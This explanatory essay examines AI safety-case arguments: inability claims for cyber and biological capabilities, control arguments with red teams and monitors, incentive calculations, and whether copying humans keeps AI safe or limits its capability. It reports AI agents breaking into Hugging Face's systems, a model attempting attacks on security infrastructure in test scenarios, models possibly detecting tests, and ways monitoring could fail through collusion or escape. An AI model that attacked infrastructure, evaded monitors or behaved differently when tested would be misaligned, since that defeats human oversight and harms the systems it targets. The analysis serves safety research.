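On 7 August 2026, OpenAI gave up an important inability claim. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for managing severe risks, uses the level Critical for the most dangerous cybersecurity abilities. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had yet to release. It based this conclusion on expert assessments and on evaluations from only the previous few days. An inability argument fails once the developer can no longer support the premise that the model lacks the ability, which can happen well before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous.

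Stronger evidence came within a month, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. A model meets this threshold if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a high-level goal. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test that uses known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the material had reached the model in training, so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws, and Astra again did much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A perfect score is good evidence that a model has an ability, but it doesn't set an upper limit on that ability.

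Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) introduced GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. OpenAI could not justify the release with an inability argument for cybersecurity.

Neither condition for the Critical level mentions human ability. Skilled people also find unknown flaws and plan new attacks, so a system could cross the threshold and still be within the reach of a large enough group of humans. A more recent model raises the same issue about totals. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, one level above its High rating for GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI said that the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and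 that 588 of these vulnerabilities were previously unknown. A specialist might have been able to write any one of these exploits, which would satisfy the per-step bound, but an inability argument has to deal with all 948.

Anthropic's position on chemical and biological weapons is more mixed. The company labels abilities that would help someone make known weapons CB-1, and those that would help someone make new ones CB-2. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities in the model's July 2026 system card, the testing report that accompanies it. It also treats Claude Sonnet 5.5, a later model, as CB-1, and released it with the same protections against misuse as Opus 5. So the company relies on safeguards for known weapons but still claims inability for new ones. Both arguments can apply to the same model because each concerns a particular outcome.

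The remaining claim has become harder to make. *Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's June 2026 system card for that model and Mythos 5, judged that neither crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic also judged that the later Mythos 5.1 did not cross the threshold. MCNAIR, which published an independent review of that decision, describes the threshold as the point where a well-resourced team could use the model instead of the extremely specialised experts it would otherwise need.

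A faithful imitator of those experts would cross the CB-2 threshold without being better than any of them. The same is true of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 5 had not crossed it, partly because the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. An exact copy of that staff would be human-bounded, but it is what the threshold is meant to detect. The other part of the test is whether AI has dramatically accelerated the company's research, measured by total results over calendar time. In both areas, an inability argument fails if the model has human-level ability.

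### Control assumes the worst about motive

When a system is too capable for an inability argument, a developer can try to show that safeguards would stop it from causing a catastrophe. For this kind of control argument, Clymer and colleagues assume that some AI systems and some users will pursue their best strategy for causing one. A red team then plays their role and tries to defeat the safeguards. Safeguards that hold against a determined saboteur should also hold against a copy of a decent person, so the developer does not need to know which of the two it has.

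The developer does need a limit on the AI system's ability, relative to the safeguards and the people who test them. Balesni and colleagues require a red team that is better at subverting the safeguards than the AI system could be, because otherwise the red team's failure is little evidence of what the system would manage. Human-level ability is not enough to settle whether a system is under control. A bookkeeper of average talent is under control if the auditor understands accounts, but not if the auditor approves everything without checking.

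The limit can be above or below the ability of a typical person. Red teams have some advantages over the system they imitate. Clymer and colleagues mention private knowledge of the safeguards, the chance to refine an attack over many tries, and help from other AI systems. With these advantages, a team might outdo a system that is better at ordinary work than any of the team's members. But a firm with few overseers and poor safeguards could lose control of a system no cleverer than its staff, and more easily if the system ran much faster than they did. A system so capable that people cannot reliably evaluate its work might also have plans that no red team has thought of. Clymer and colleagues doubt that a developer could then show its red team to be good enough, although they note that a system busy with assigned work cannot use all its computing power to escape.

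Control arguments still rely on good motives. The red team must want to succeed, because a team whose employer would prefer a quick release may stop looking too soon. The arguments also require that nobody steal or alter the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief could run the model without safeguards. Where one AI system monitors another, Clymer and colleagues say that the developer must justify its trust in the monitor with a trustworthiness argument. If the monitor is also trained to imitate people, the developer must make the full motivational claim about the monitor, even if it assumed nothing about the motives of the monitored system.

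OpenAI's case for Astra combines these arguments and gives motive more weight than Balesni and colleagues would have allowed in 2024. The company aimed to prevent harm from both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. To prevent harm from unauthorised actions, it relies first on alignment and describes rapid detection and containment as a "second layer of defense". It says these safeguards cannot replace good alignment as capabilities increase.

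Part of the evidence comes from a test modelled on an incident in July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test gave models very difficult tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it would be much weaker evidence if Astra had recognised the situation as a test. In November, OpenAI was still concerned that a model might recognise a test and change its behaviour, according to The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила ИИ-модель для кибербезопасности GPT-6 Cyber*, which draws on reporting by The Verge.

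The same report describes a move back towards control. At the end of September, OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models for the second time in three months, after a series of incidents with its agents. It resumed training in October with stronger protections and the models disconnected from the internet.

### Managing imitations as staff

Cohen wanted operators to control his workforce of imitations through incentives. He thought real people could stay in charge of as many as seven billion of them, because whoever controls what the imitations observe can reward or punish them at almost no cost and watch everything they do. He compared this to keeping power over a very large number of people, a problem he considered historically solvable. A commenter replied that no historical solution had been very robust, and that holding so much power might corrupt the operators' values.

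Clymer and colleagues classify incentive arguments under trustworthiness, not control, and their mathematics shows why. Let D be the value that a system places on carrying on as normal, W the value of succeeding at something forbidden, L the value of being caught, and p the probability of being caught. The system has no reason to try if

D > (1 − p)W + pL

which, when W is greater than both D and L, means that p must be greater than (W − D)/(W − L).

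An imitation of a clerk who values her normal life at 10, a successful theft at 15 and disgrace at −90 will stay honest if the chance of being caught is more than 5/105, or about 5%. A system that values normal life and disgrace the same way, but values total control at 10,000, will stay honest only if that chance is more than 9,990/10,090, or about 99%. The office, the penalty and the auditor are the same in both cases, so the required rate of detection rises only because the second system has a different goal.

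A control argument in the strict sense is meant to show that p is close to 1, so that W hardly matters. An incentive argument can rely on a lower p because it adds a claim about what the system wants. Clymer and colleagues rate incentive arguments as weak to moderate in strength because assumptions about an AI system's motives are hard to justify. For human imitations, the assumption is the motivational claim that the copies fear dismissal and value approval roughly as the demonstrators do, and do not want power much more than they do. The claim also has to hold for prizes that the demonstrators were never offered.

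People also respond differently to pressure. Clymer and colleagues asked thirty people how they would react to a misaligned AI system that threatened to make them suffer later. About 17% said they would not report it, and two said they would break into an office to help it. This is weak evidence, since it comes from thirty answers to a hypothetical question, but accurate imitations of those people, used to monitor other AI systems, would include the same minority.

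Using many copies of one person also makes it harder to raise p by having AI systems report on one another. Such reporting works best if the systems have different goals and therefore little reason to collude, so Clymer and colleagues suggest training them to differ. Ten thousand faithful copies of one accountant would all have her goals, and if she would ignore a friend's wrongdoing, each copy might ignore the others'. Copying people from many households, as Cohen proposed, would restore some of the variety that makes human colleagues useful as witnesses.

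## Is it enough for a system to want what a person would want?

A copied accountant will respond to incentives as the real one does only if training has copied what she wants. Assume for now that training has done this perfectly. (For models that have also had reinforcement learning, this assumes a great deal.) A developer who wants to give the copy more power than any accountant has can then argue as follows:

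1. The system has the motives of its demonstrator.
2. The demonstrator is benign. With the power she has now, she would not try to cause the harm in question.
3. She would stay benign with far more power than any person has ever held.
4. The system would therefore not try to cause the harm, however powerful it became.

This is the alignment-by-imitation argument, and it needs no limit on ability. Let q(p) be the probability that the demonstrator would try to cause the harm if she had power p. Premise 2 is that q is low at the levels of power people actually have, and premise 3 is that it stays low at levels nobody has had. Premise 3 is hard to support because everything we have observed about people comes from the lower range. Kings and dictators extend that range somewhat, but even they needed other people's labour and loyalty. A demonstrator's clean record, like that of the bank clerk without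 a key, would look the same if q rose steeply at some level of power she never reached.

### Extinction and domination

How benign the demonstrator has to be depends on the harm being ruled out. Cohen and Hutter can assume little about her motives, because they want to rule out human extinction, which it seems nearly everyone would refuse to cause. Grilo gave two reasons for this refusal in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of their paper. A person who endorsed extinction would be endorsing her own death and the deaths of her family and friends. People also seek power partly to win praise, and after extinction nobody would be left to give it.

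These reasons fit a human ruler better than a copy of one. A copy running on a computer could outlive humanity, and a million copies could praise one another. The copy would still have the demonstrator's affection for particular people and her concern for people in general. Those motives are probably enough in most cases, but Grilo's argument relies on more than these.

Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people do want mass death, citing radical environmentalists who call for voluntary extinction or a much smaller population, religious extremists who call for the death of all non-believers, and racists who want to eliminate other races. Grilo replied that such groups would not train the most powerful models, since Google's Gemini had cost $630 million. He expected leading models to keep imitating most people, and thought few of those who call for a smaller population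 would be willing to kill anyone.

The point about cost is weaker than it looks, because an imitator trained on nearly everyone's writing has also learned from extremists, and a user who supplies the right context may get a good imitation of one without training anything. Grilo also observed, correctly, that six billion deaths would be terrible but "still quite far from human extinction", so an argument that imitators won't cause extinction could succeed without ruling out killing on that scale.

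Refusing to dominate other people is a harder standard to meet. Matthew Barnett wrote that if a human gained near-omnipotence, "some individuals would absolutely choose to subjugate the rest of humanity". Grilo did not think this was the best comparison, because there would probably be many imitators and none would become nearly omnipotent overnight. New inventions have historically spread across the economy, so he saw a strong prior against one AI gaining control over all the other AIs and all humans.

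Barnett answered that this supported his own view that imitators would be safe because they were weak. He was right, since Grilo's reply relies on limiting how much power any one system gets, rather than on the demonstrator staying benign. If there are 1,000 independent imitators and one in ten would seize control given the chance, about 100 will want to, and everyone's safety depends on whether the other 900 can stop them. If all 1,000 are copies of one person, either all of them will want to seize control or none will.

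People could also lose out even if no tyrant took power. Barnett expected biological humans to become a shrinking fraction of a world full of AIs, and compared their position to that of hunter-gatherers threatened by industrial societies. He pointed out that even younger generations pose ordinary risks to older ones, for example when they vote to cut medical spending. Grilo did not consider a shrinking share of resources a great risk unless people were likely to suffer significantly more than they do in typical lives.

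They disagree partly about which outcomes count as harm. But if a developer wants to exclude this outcome, the demonstrator needs a more demanding virtue than reluctance to kill or rule. She has to keep sharing with people who can no longer bargain with her, vote her out or do anything she needs. Many decent people have lived comfortably in societies that treated such groups badly.

### How power changes conduct

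The careers of powerful people are a poor guide to what power does to a person, because ruthless people may be more likely to seek power. This problem matters less to a developer, who can choose a demonstrator who never sought it. The developer needs to know how power would change someone who was given it, which researchers can study by assigning power at random.

Many earlier experiments asked people to remember or imagine having power. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues criticise that method in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), because participants may guess what the researchers expect and because imagining power is not the same as having it. They gave randomly chosen leaders power over real money in variants of the dictator game, in which one player alone decides how to divide a sum. A leader had more power if she had more followers or more payout options. Selfish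 choices destroyed wealth, since every 5 units the leader gained cost her followers 6.

In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders with more followers or more options made more corrupt choices. The second experiment had 240 participants and ran over repeated decisions. Participants indicated what a responsible leader should do, and the researchers told the leaders about this norm, so leaders who took too much knew they were breaking it. Corruption was highest among leaders with both high power and high baseline testosterone. People who scored high on honesty began with less selfish choices, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

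Bendahan and colleagues explain the effect with a simple model. Let x be how much the leader takes and n the most that the social norm allows. Her utility is

U(x) = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

where L is the money she starts with, l is her gain from each unit she takes, and c(p) is the psychological cost of each unit beyond the norm when she has power p. The model assumes, on the basis of earlier studies, that c falls as power rises. Up to n, taking more costs her nothing. Beyond n, she takes more only if l is greater than c(p).

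In this model, conduct can change abruptly. If l is 5 and c is 6, the leader stops exactly at the norm. If a promotion lowers c to 4, she takes everything she can. Before the promotion, nobody could tell from her choices whether c was 6 or 60, although with a c of 60 she might have stayed honest in almost any position. A perfect copy of her would inherit the whole function c(p), including the part no employer has seen, so power would change the copy's conduct as it changes hers.

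A follow-up study clearly supports the 2015 finding about payout options but only weakly supports the one about followers. In *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019), Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues used the same procedure with 445 business students at a European university and randomly made 177 of them leaders. Each leader had one or three followers and three or four payout options. Leaders with four options behaved more selfishly, as in the earlier study. Leaders with three followers showed less principled moral reasoning than leaders with one, meaning they relied less on justice and the good of all when they thought about moral problems. The researchers report only suggestive evidence that having more followers made leaders behave more selfishly, through this change in reasoning.

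Even the clearer half has two possible explanations. With three options, a leader could earn at most €13.50, and her followers would get at least €6.50. With four, she could earn €18.50 and leave them with €0.50. Having more options may have changed her, or she may always have been willing to turn down the smaller prize but take the larger one. A copy of her would behave the same way in either case. The difference matters to a developer screening demonstrators, because a realistic temptation can expose an existing motive but not one that only great power would create.

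The findings on testosterone also suggest that power affects people differently. Mead (2018) noted that not everyone misuses power, and looked at whether it increases narcissism most in people with high testosterone. The effect may also depend on how much power a person has. Giurge and colleagues cite an experiment by Handgraaf and others in which power made people more selfish, but less so when the other person was entirely powerless. If that result generalizes, gaining absolute power might even bring out a sense of responsibility.

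These experiments gave people far less power than power over humanity. Leaders in the 2019 study controlled at most three people and less than €20 of their own earnings. Researchers cannot randomly assign people to rule the world, so experiments cannot establish premise 3. But they do give a reason not to assume it, because conduct changed with quite small differences in power, even among people who scored well for honesty.

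### Could secure power make people better?

A 2026 forum essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, argues that history is a misleading guide to how a person would behave if she controlled an obedient artificial superintelligence (ASI), a machine far more capable than any human. Past rulers, it argues, were never secure. Many faced death or torture if they lost power, and their advisers had strong reasons to flatter them. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could always ask it for the truth, and could make everyone else rich while giving up almost nothing. The author expects most people to behave better in that position and, given decades or centuries, to become better people.

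The mechanism is plausible. Fear and scarcity explain a good deal of cruelty, and someone who gives little to charity might give much more if giving cost nothing. But the author admits to guessing, describes the support from psychology as indirect, and learned about one of the main historical examples, Russian serfdom, entirely by asking AI models. The author puts the risk of very bad outcomes at 1% to 10% for the people most likely to gain control. Even this optimistic estimate is 10 to 100 times the illustrative limit of 0.1% in Clymer and colleagues' safety-case report.

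The essay is also in tension with Grilo's reply, because Grilo expects many imitators to hold one another in check, while the essay attributes much of the harm that powerful people do to rivalry. A copy that its operators can switch off, or that has to compete with other AIs, does not have secure power. Its position is closer to that of a medieval king whose relatives might try to take the throne. Spreading power among many systems makes it harder for any one of them to dominate, but may also give each more reason to seek dominance.

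### Human safety problems

A demonstrator could resist every temptation and still do great harm by misjudging a situation. In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Wei Dai points out that machine learning systems that do well on examples like their training data often fail after a distribution shift, when they face situations unlike those in training. They may also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be free of similar problems. For example, a player might find that creatures which seem sentient have evolved inside a computer game. She would have to decide whether she may switch it off, and whether it matters if she saves the game first but never means to resume it, or if an identical copy is running elsewhere. Leaving the game on is not automatically the safe choice, because it uses resources that might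 do more good in some other way.

People call such weaknesses human safety problems. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a description of a person as a badly designed AI that is safe only in the sense of "having passed certain tests for a very narrow distribution of inputs". A commenter under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen's 2019 proposal, argued that if humans are not safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, imitations of them will not be safe either.

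The cautious learners in Cohen's designs can ask the demonstrator, but that does not solve this problem, because her answer may be poor if the situation is as new to her as it is to the system.

People do have some protection, because their instincts and explicit reasoning can check each other. An argument for killing a whole class of people, for example, may seem sound but feel monstrous. Explicit reasoning has also worked well in surroundings very different from those of our distant ancestors. But instincts and reasoning can fail together, since people are good at finding arguments for what they already want, and a persuasive ideology can override an instinct against killing. It is also unclear what a person should do when she notices that the two conflict. These protections help a person who has time and honest friends to consult, but they help less when she must settle many strange questions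 quickly or when someone cleverer is trying to mislead her.

Good intentions also don't prevent harm caused by ignorance. The essay on secure power suggests that under dictatorships, famines from poor management have killed at least ten times as many people as malice has. In one of its examples, a regional party chief assured the Soviet leader Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he severely reduced production in later years. According to the essay, an honest superintelligence would prevent such mistakes by advising the ruler. An imitator with only human knowledge and human advisers would lack that help, and it might make its mistakes on a larger scale.

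### Choosing whom to copy, and for what

A developer has one advantage over voters and revolutionaries, because she can choose almost anyone as the demonstrator. She could exclude everyone who has ever sought power or has a record of cruelty. This would help with premise 2, and it would probably rule out most of the people Miller worries about. It would help less with premise 3, because a good record reflects behavior in ordinary life, and the honest leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment were still susceptible to power. She could also offer candidates real temptations, with money they could keep and no obvious observer, but she could only test them with as much power as she could safely give them.

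The most trustworthy demonstrators could be quite different people from the most representative ones, because selecting for one quality also selects for others that correlate with it. For example, if philosophical skill correlates with atheism, a panel of the most skilled philosophers will include too few believers to represent humanity. People who object to the panel's views may then see the whole project as an attempt to rule them, and they may be partly right.

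Another response is to copy a group of people and require it to agree. If each member independently had a 10% chance of supporting a seizure of control, the chance that a majority of nine would support it would be about 0.09%. The essay on secure power also concludes that a small cooperative group is probably safer than one person, because an exceptionally bad member is less likely to get full control.

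The calculation depends heavily on the members' risks being independent. If there is a 5% chance that the position itself would corrupt everyone who held it, the panel's risk cannot fall below 5%, however many members it has. The calculation also requires the members to decide together. Cohen's multi-household design acts like one household at a time, so each decision would still carry the risk of a single household.

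The remaining option is to give the copy only work that the demonstrator already does, in surroundings she would recognise. A copied loan officer who sees one ordinary application at a time has little reason to behave differently from the original. The developer can also ensure that the copy gains nothing from its decisions. Giurge and colleagues cite research by Lammers and Stapel in which power made people rely more on rules when a decision would not affect them, and more on outcomes when the decision would benefit them. A more ambitious proposal would place a whole-brain emulation, a running copy of a particular person's brain, in a familiar and supportive virtual world with other people for company, so that it faced new situations only when it was ready.

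Restricting the system to narrow work is the most dependable of these measures because it avoids premise 3. The developer no longer has to know what the loan officer would do with absolute power, as long as nobody gives that power to her copy. But this also gives up the main appeal of the alignment-by-imitation argument, that good motives would make it safe to let the system become powerful. Cohen wanted his imitations to police the world, a job no demonstrator has ever had.

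## Does copying people limit what a system can do?

A developer who doesn't want to rely on how anyone would behave with great power can rely instead on the capability claim, that a copy of a person can do no more than the person. This claim is most plausible for a single copy running at ordinary speed. Even that copy can outperform the people it imitates in some ways, and it may fall well short of them in others.

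Whether an AI trained to imitate people can outdo them depends largely on what counts as outdoing them. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, sets out four standards. The AI's errors could be smaller than people's average error, the error of their averaged answer, or the errors of the best single person. The hardest standard is to beat a panel that passes each question to whichever member will get closest to the truth. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the first three standards, and calls beating the panel "super-strong" superhuman performance.

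### Averaging out mistakes

Suppose five clerks post each invoice to one of two accounts. Each clerk always posts the same type of invoice to the same account, and chooses the right account for 70% of the types. Their mistakes are independent. An imitation learner trains on all their records, which don't identify who posted each invoice.

For a type that three of the five clerks get right, the trained system gives the right account a probability of 60%. If it samples from its predictions, it will post 70% of all invoices correctly, the same as any of the clerks. If it always picks the more probable account, it follows the majority, and is right whenever at least three clerks are. The chance of that is

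10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

So the system is right 84% of the time, and beats every clerk it learned from.

Developers control this choice with a setting called temperature. In the usual version, the system raises each probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the predictions unchanged. For the invoice that three clerks in five get right, the system's chance of choosing the right account is 60% at a temperature of 1, 69% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.1.

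Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved that lowering the temperature is necessary for this kind of gain. If all the demonstrators face the same mix of situations, an ideal imitator that samples at a temperature of 1 scores the average of their scores, which cannot exceed the highest of them. The improvement therefore comes from a change the developer makes after training, and the adjusted system is no longer a faithful imitator. If 20 such invoices arrive in a row, a faithful imitator will get all of them right about once in 27,000 attempts, while a system adjusted to a temperature of 0.1 will do so about 70% of the time. Each posting in such a run is one that most of the clerks would have made, so the per-step bound holds, but none of the clerks could get 20 in a row right that often. The guarantee for Cohen and colleagues' cautious learner would not apply to the adjusted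 system, because the guarantee depends on keeping each action's probability close to the demonstrator's.

The vote helps only if the mistakes differ. If all five clerks learned from the same faulty manual, they would be wrong about the same 30% of types, and so would the majority. If the clerks made independent mistakes but each was right about only 40% of types, the majority would be right about roughly 32%, which is worse than any single clerk.

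### The chess experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on roughly a billion games from Lichess, a chess website. They trained small language models, with 50 million parameters each, to predict the next character in a written record of moves. They did not give the models the rules or a representation of the board. One model trained only on games between players rated up to 1000, and others had rating caps of 1300 and 1500. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, at three of its weaker settings. A model that failed five times to produce a legal move lost the game.

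At a temperature of 0.001, where sampling is nearly deterministic, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. On that scale, a player 450 points stronger than her opponent should score roughly nine points out of ten. At a temperature of 1 the advantage disappeared, as the proof predicts.

The gain came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder at a critical moment, and different players blunder in different ways, so the sound move is often still the most common one.

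The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its demonstrators at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its data was not varied enough, and found that players' choices in common positions became more alike as the cap rose. On their account, people rated 1000 play roughly like people rated 1500 with random slips added, but the difference between 1500 and 2000 involves more than slips. Averaging removes slips but can't supply an understanding of the game that none of the players has. The two models that improved were still far weaker than a good club player, and Zhang and colleagues warn against citing the result as evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond human experts.

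A follow-up shows how much averaging can improve on individual experts under ideal conditions. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, built a network of facts about fictional people and places, so that no model could already have been trained on them. Each simulated expert knew 20% of the facts and held a random false belief in place of each of the others. GPT-2, trained on what 100 such experts wrote, completed more than 80% of the facts correctly at a temperature of zero. The right answer could be the most common one even when only a fifth of the experts gave it, because the wrong answers were scattered over many alternatives. Real people tend to share their misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues acknowledge, so averaging over a real crowd would help less.

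### Pooling what different people know

An imitator can also beat its demonstrators without any change of temperature, if they write mostly about what they know. Cunningham observes that a language model answers questions about water like a hydrologist and questions about bugs like an entomologist. (It also answers questions about astrology like an astrologer.)

Suppose a lawyer is right about 90% of legal questions and 50% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer is the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 70%. If each of them writes 80% of the text on their own subject, an imitator trained on both will score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82% on either subject. Abreu and colleagues prove that an imitator of two experts, a and b, can beat both in this way only if

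E[(r(a, x) − r(b, x)) × (g(a, x) − g(b, x))] > 0

where r(a, x) is how well expert a does on question x, g(a, x) is the share of the text about x that comes from a, and E is the average over the test questions. In the example, this average is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If both experts wrote equally about everything, it would be zero and the imitator would score 70%, the same as they do. If each preferred to write about the other's subject, it would be negative and the imitator would score only 58%. Cunningham suspects that something like this happens with conspiracy theories and partisan politics, where the people who talk most may be the least accurate.

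Abreu and colleagues also tested this kind of pooling, with experts who each knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was close to perfect, and it was higher when the experts kept more strictly to their own subjects. A single copy of such a model, running at ordinary speed, would give correct answers about far more facts than any of the experts it imitates.

It is harder to combine facts that are spread across different people. In a simple case, adapted from Cunningham's mathematical model, a machine has two switches whose effects on its output add up. Ana and Ben have both seen it produce 15 units with both switches on. Ana has also seen it produce 9 with only the first switch off, and Ben has seen it produce 11 with only the second off. Neither can say what happens with both off, because each knows the effect of only one switch. A system that learned from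 both people's observations could work out that turning off the first switch lowers output by 6 units and turning off the second lowers it by 4, so the machine would produce 5 with both off.

Language models have been much worse at combining facts from different experts than at repeating one expert's answer. Abreu and colleagues asked two-step questions, such as who governs the place where a certain person was born, when one expert knew only the birthplace and another only the governor. A model with a billion parameters had learned nearly all the single facts, yet it answered 34% of these questions correctly, compared with 20% for a method that guessed from simple patterns. Wording the single facts in more varied ways raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Its accuracy passed 60% when it wrote out the intermediate fact before answering. Writing out the birthplace splits the question into two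 easier ones, each of which some expert could have answered.

### Knowing more than one can say

People often recognise quality they could not produce. An editor may know at once which of two headlines is better, without being able to explain why or write the best one herself. Cunningham calls this tacit knowledge. A model that has learned to predict her ratings contains what she knows in a form a computer can search. It can score thousands of candidate headlines and keep the one she would have rated highest.

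As evidence, Cunningham cites an experiment by Stiennon and others, who trained a model on people's judgements of summaries. Other people preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70% of the time. He doubts the comparison was quite fair, since the human writers may not have been trying to meet the raters' standards.

A pure imitator of the editor would write the headlines she writes. Learning to predict her ratings is also a form of imitation, but searching for the headline that gets the highest rating is not. Today's leading models go through a similar process when reinforcement learning rewards them for answers that people prefer.

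In 2023, Cunningham found little clear evidence that systems trained to imitate people outperformed them, partly because of how developers measured performance. Many tests used people's answers as the answer key. If the people who labelled a set of photographs all missed a dog in the background, a system that found it would lose a mark. A system could therefore score just below the human level on such a test and still detect more than people do.

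### Predicting is harder than writing

Some of what people write comes from observation rather than their own ideas, such as a record of where Venus appeared on a given night. Cunningham suggests that a model asked where Venus will be might answer using its demonstrators' theory, while a model asked to continue a record of observations might follow a pattern that no astronomer had noticed. He knew of no clear case of a model doing the latter.

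The decision theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting all the text on the internet keeps getting harder beyond the level of human intelligence. Suppose a page lists the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. The writer of "8,051, 83, 97" only had to multiply, but a reader who has to predict the last two numbers from the first must factorise 8,051. If the primes are hundreds of digits long, the writer can still multiply them easily, but nobody can factorise the product. Similarly, a scientist who reports a result has already run the experiment, while a system that predicts the report has to foresee the result.

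Copying people's mistakes need not limit a system's ability either. Yudkowsky points out that an actress who plays you well enough to make your errors at the right moments need not be as error-prone as you are. She has to know both the right answer and how you would get it wrong. Training by prediction can therefore keep rewarding improvement after a system reaches human level, even though the system would still write what a person would have written.

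Yudkowsky also claims in his essay that the task of a GPT (a language model of the kind behind ChatGPT) is "harder than being an actual human". Critics replied that a task and a level of ability can't be compared in that way, since people also face tasks they could always do better. He endorsed a narrower reading, that the prediction task has no ceiling at human ability.

The difficulty of a task is weak evidence of how well a trained system will do it. One critic imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a player who learns nothing still wins a third of the time. The same critic distinguished two ways a model could be useful. It might reason in its own way to predict what a person would write, or it might reason by predicting the steps a person would take, and reach good conclusions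 for the same reasons the person would. A model that works mostly in the second way would be close to human level in practice, at least for a while, even if doing the task perfectly would require far more ability.

### Ability that a model does not show

If a good predictor resembles the actress, its ability could exceed anything shown in its output. A short post on the LessWrong forum suggested how this could happen. The simplest way to represent the writing of a vast number of people might be to learn a single idealised reasoner, better than any of them, along with a long list of constraints recording what each group of people does not know and which mistakes it makes. The constraints might not apply in a sufficiently unfamiliar context, and a little fine-tuning might remove them. The author said they had thought about this for about two minutes, and based it on a vague analogy with a somewhat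 less speculative hypothesis about how large networks store noisy data.

One reader objected to the analogy. If it held, a smaller network at an earlier stage should have learned the idealised reasoner without the constraints, and should therefore seem more intelligent than a larger one that predicts better. Nobody has reported this. Another reader thought a modest version of the claim had to be true, at least for factual knowledge and programming. A large model has memorised more of Wikipedia than any person has, and it would be strange if no prompt or further training could get it to use more of that knowledge than one person has. The author replied that the knowledge might be dispersed, so that some of it appears only when the text seems to come from a particular kind of writer, and no single prompt would reach all of it.

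The author and a colleague later listed several alternatives, which they also called speculative. In one, the model contains something like a separate copy of each type of person, so fine-tuning would produce only a slightly different person. In another, the model contains one broad model of the world and reasons about what each writer knows, so training it to write as someone who knows everything could produce ability beyond anything in the data.

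The chess results fit a weak form of the hypothesis. Changing the temperature was enough to make the model capped at 1000 play better than anyone in its data. But the model capped at 1500 seems to have had no such ability, so flawed demonstrations do not always enable a model to perform much better than the demonstrators.

A prompt may not help much either. In the discussion of *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities*, another forum post, one commenter imagined opening a text with "Here is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis", a famous unsolved problem, and adding that experts had checked it thoroughly. A powerful enough predictor might continue with a real proof, or it might reasonably predict a flawed one, because texts of this kind are usually wrong. The commenter still expected some limit on what a model trained only to predict text could do.

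### A snapshot of someone who learns

Imitators may also fall short of the people they copy. In 2025 the researcher Cole Wyeth proposed a way for a person to take advice safely from slightly smarter AI systems, relying in part on the argument that pure imitation is probably safe. The AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes objected that imitation can copy a person as she is at one moment but not how she learns over weeks and months. If he is right, an imitation would be much less capable than the person it replaced.

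Suppose a firm copies a trainee engineer on her first day, and the copy is as good as she is that day. A year later she has learned a new branch of the subject, while the copy can consult its notes but otherwise understands only what it did at the start. Deployed language models have the same limitation. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that developers fix a model's weights before release, so the model learns nothing from its conversations with users. It can use whatever is in its current context, but Byrnes considers this a poor substitute for learning that changes the weights.

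A copy that works alone for a long time may also drift from what its demonstrator would do. Cunningham notes that errors compound in imitation learning, because each mistake leads to a situation that the demonstrator was less likely to meet, so the copy has fewer relevant demonstrations to draw on. If the copy has a 1% chance of making such a mistake at each step, it has a 63% chance of making at least one within 100 steps.

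Byrnes proposed testing his claim with AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself. AlphaZero would practice chess until it reached grandmaster level, a rating of about 2500. An ordinary language-model network would then train on every stage of that progress, after which its weights would be fixed and it would have to continue the trend by itself. Byrnes was confident that the network would never reach 3500, which is far beyond any human, although AlphaZero could with more practice. Wyeth at first agreed, but later said that a future imitation learner could reach 3500 if it had the same access to simulated games as AlphaZero and could play about as many of them.

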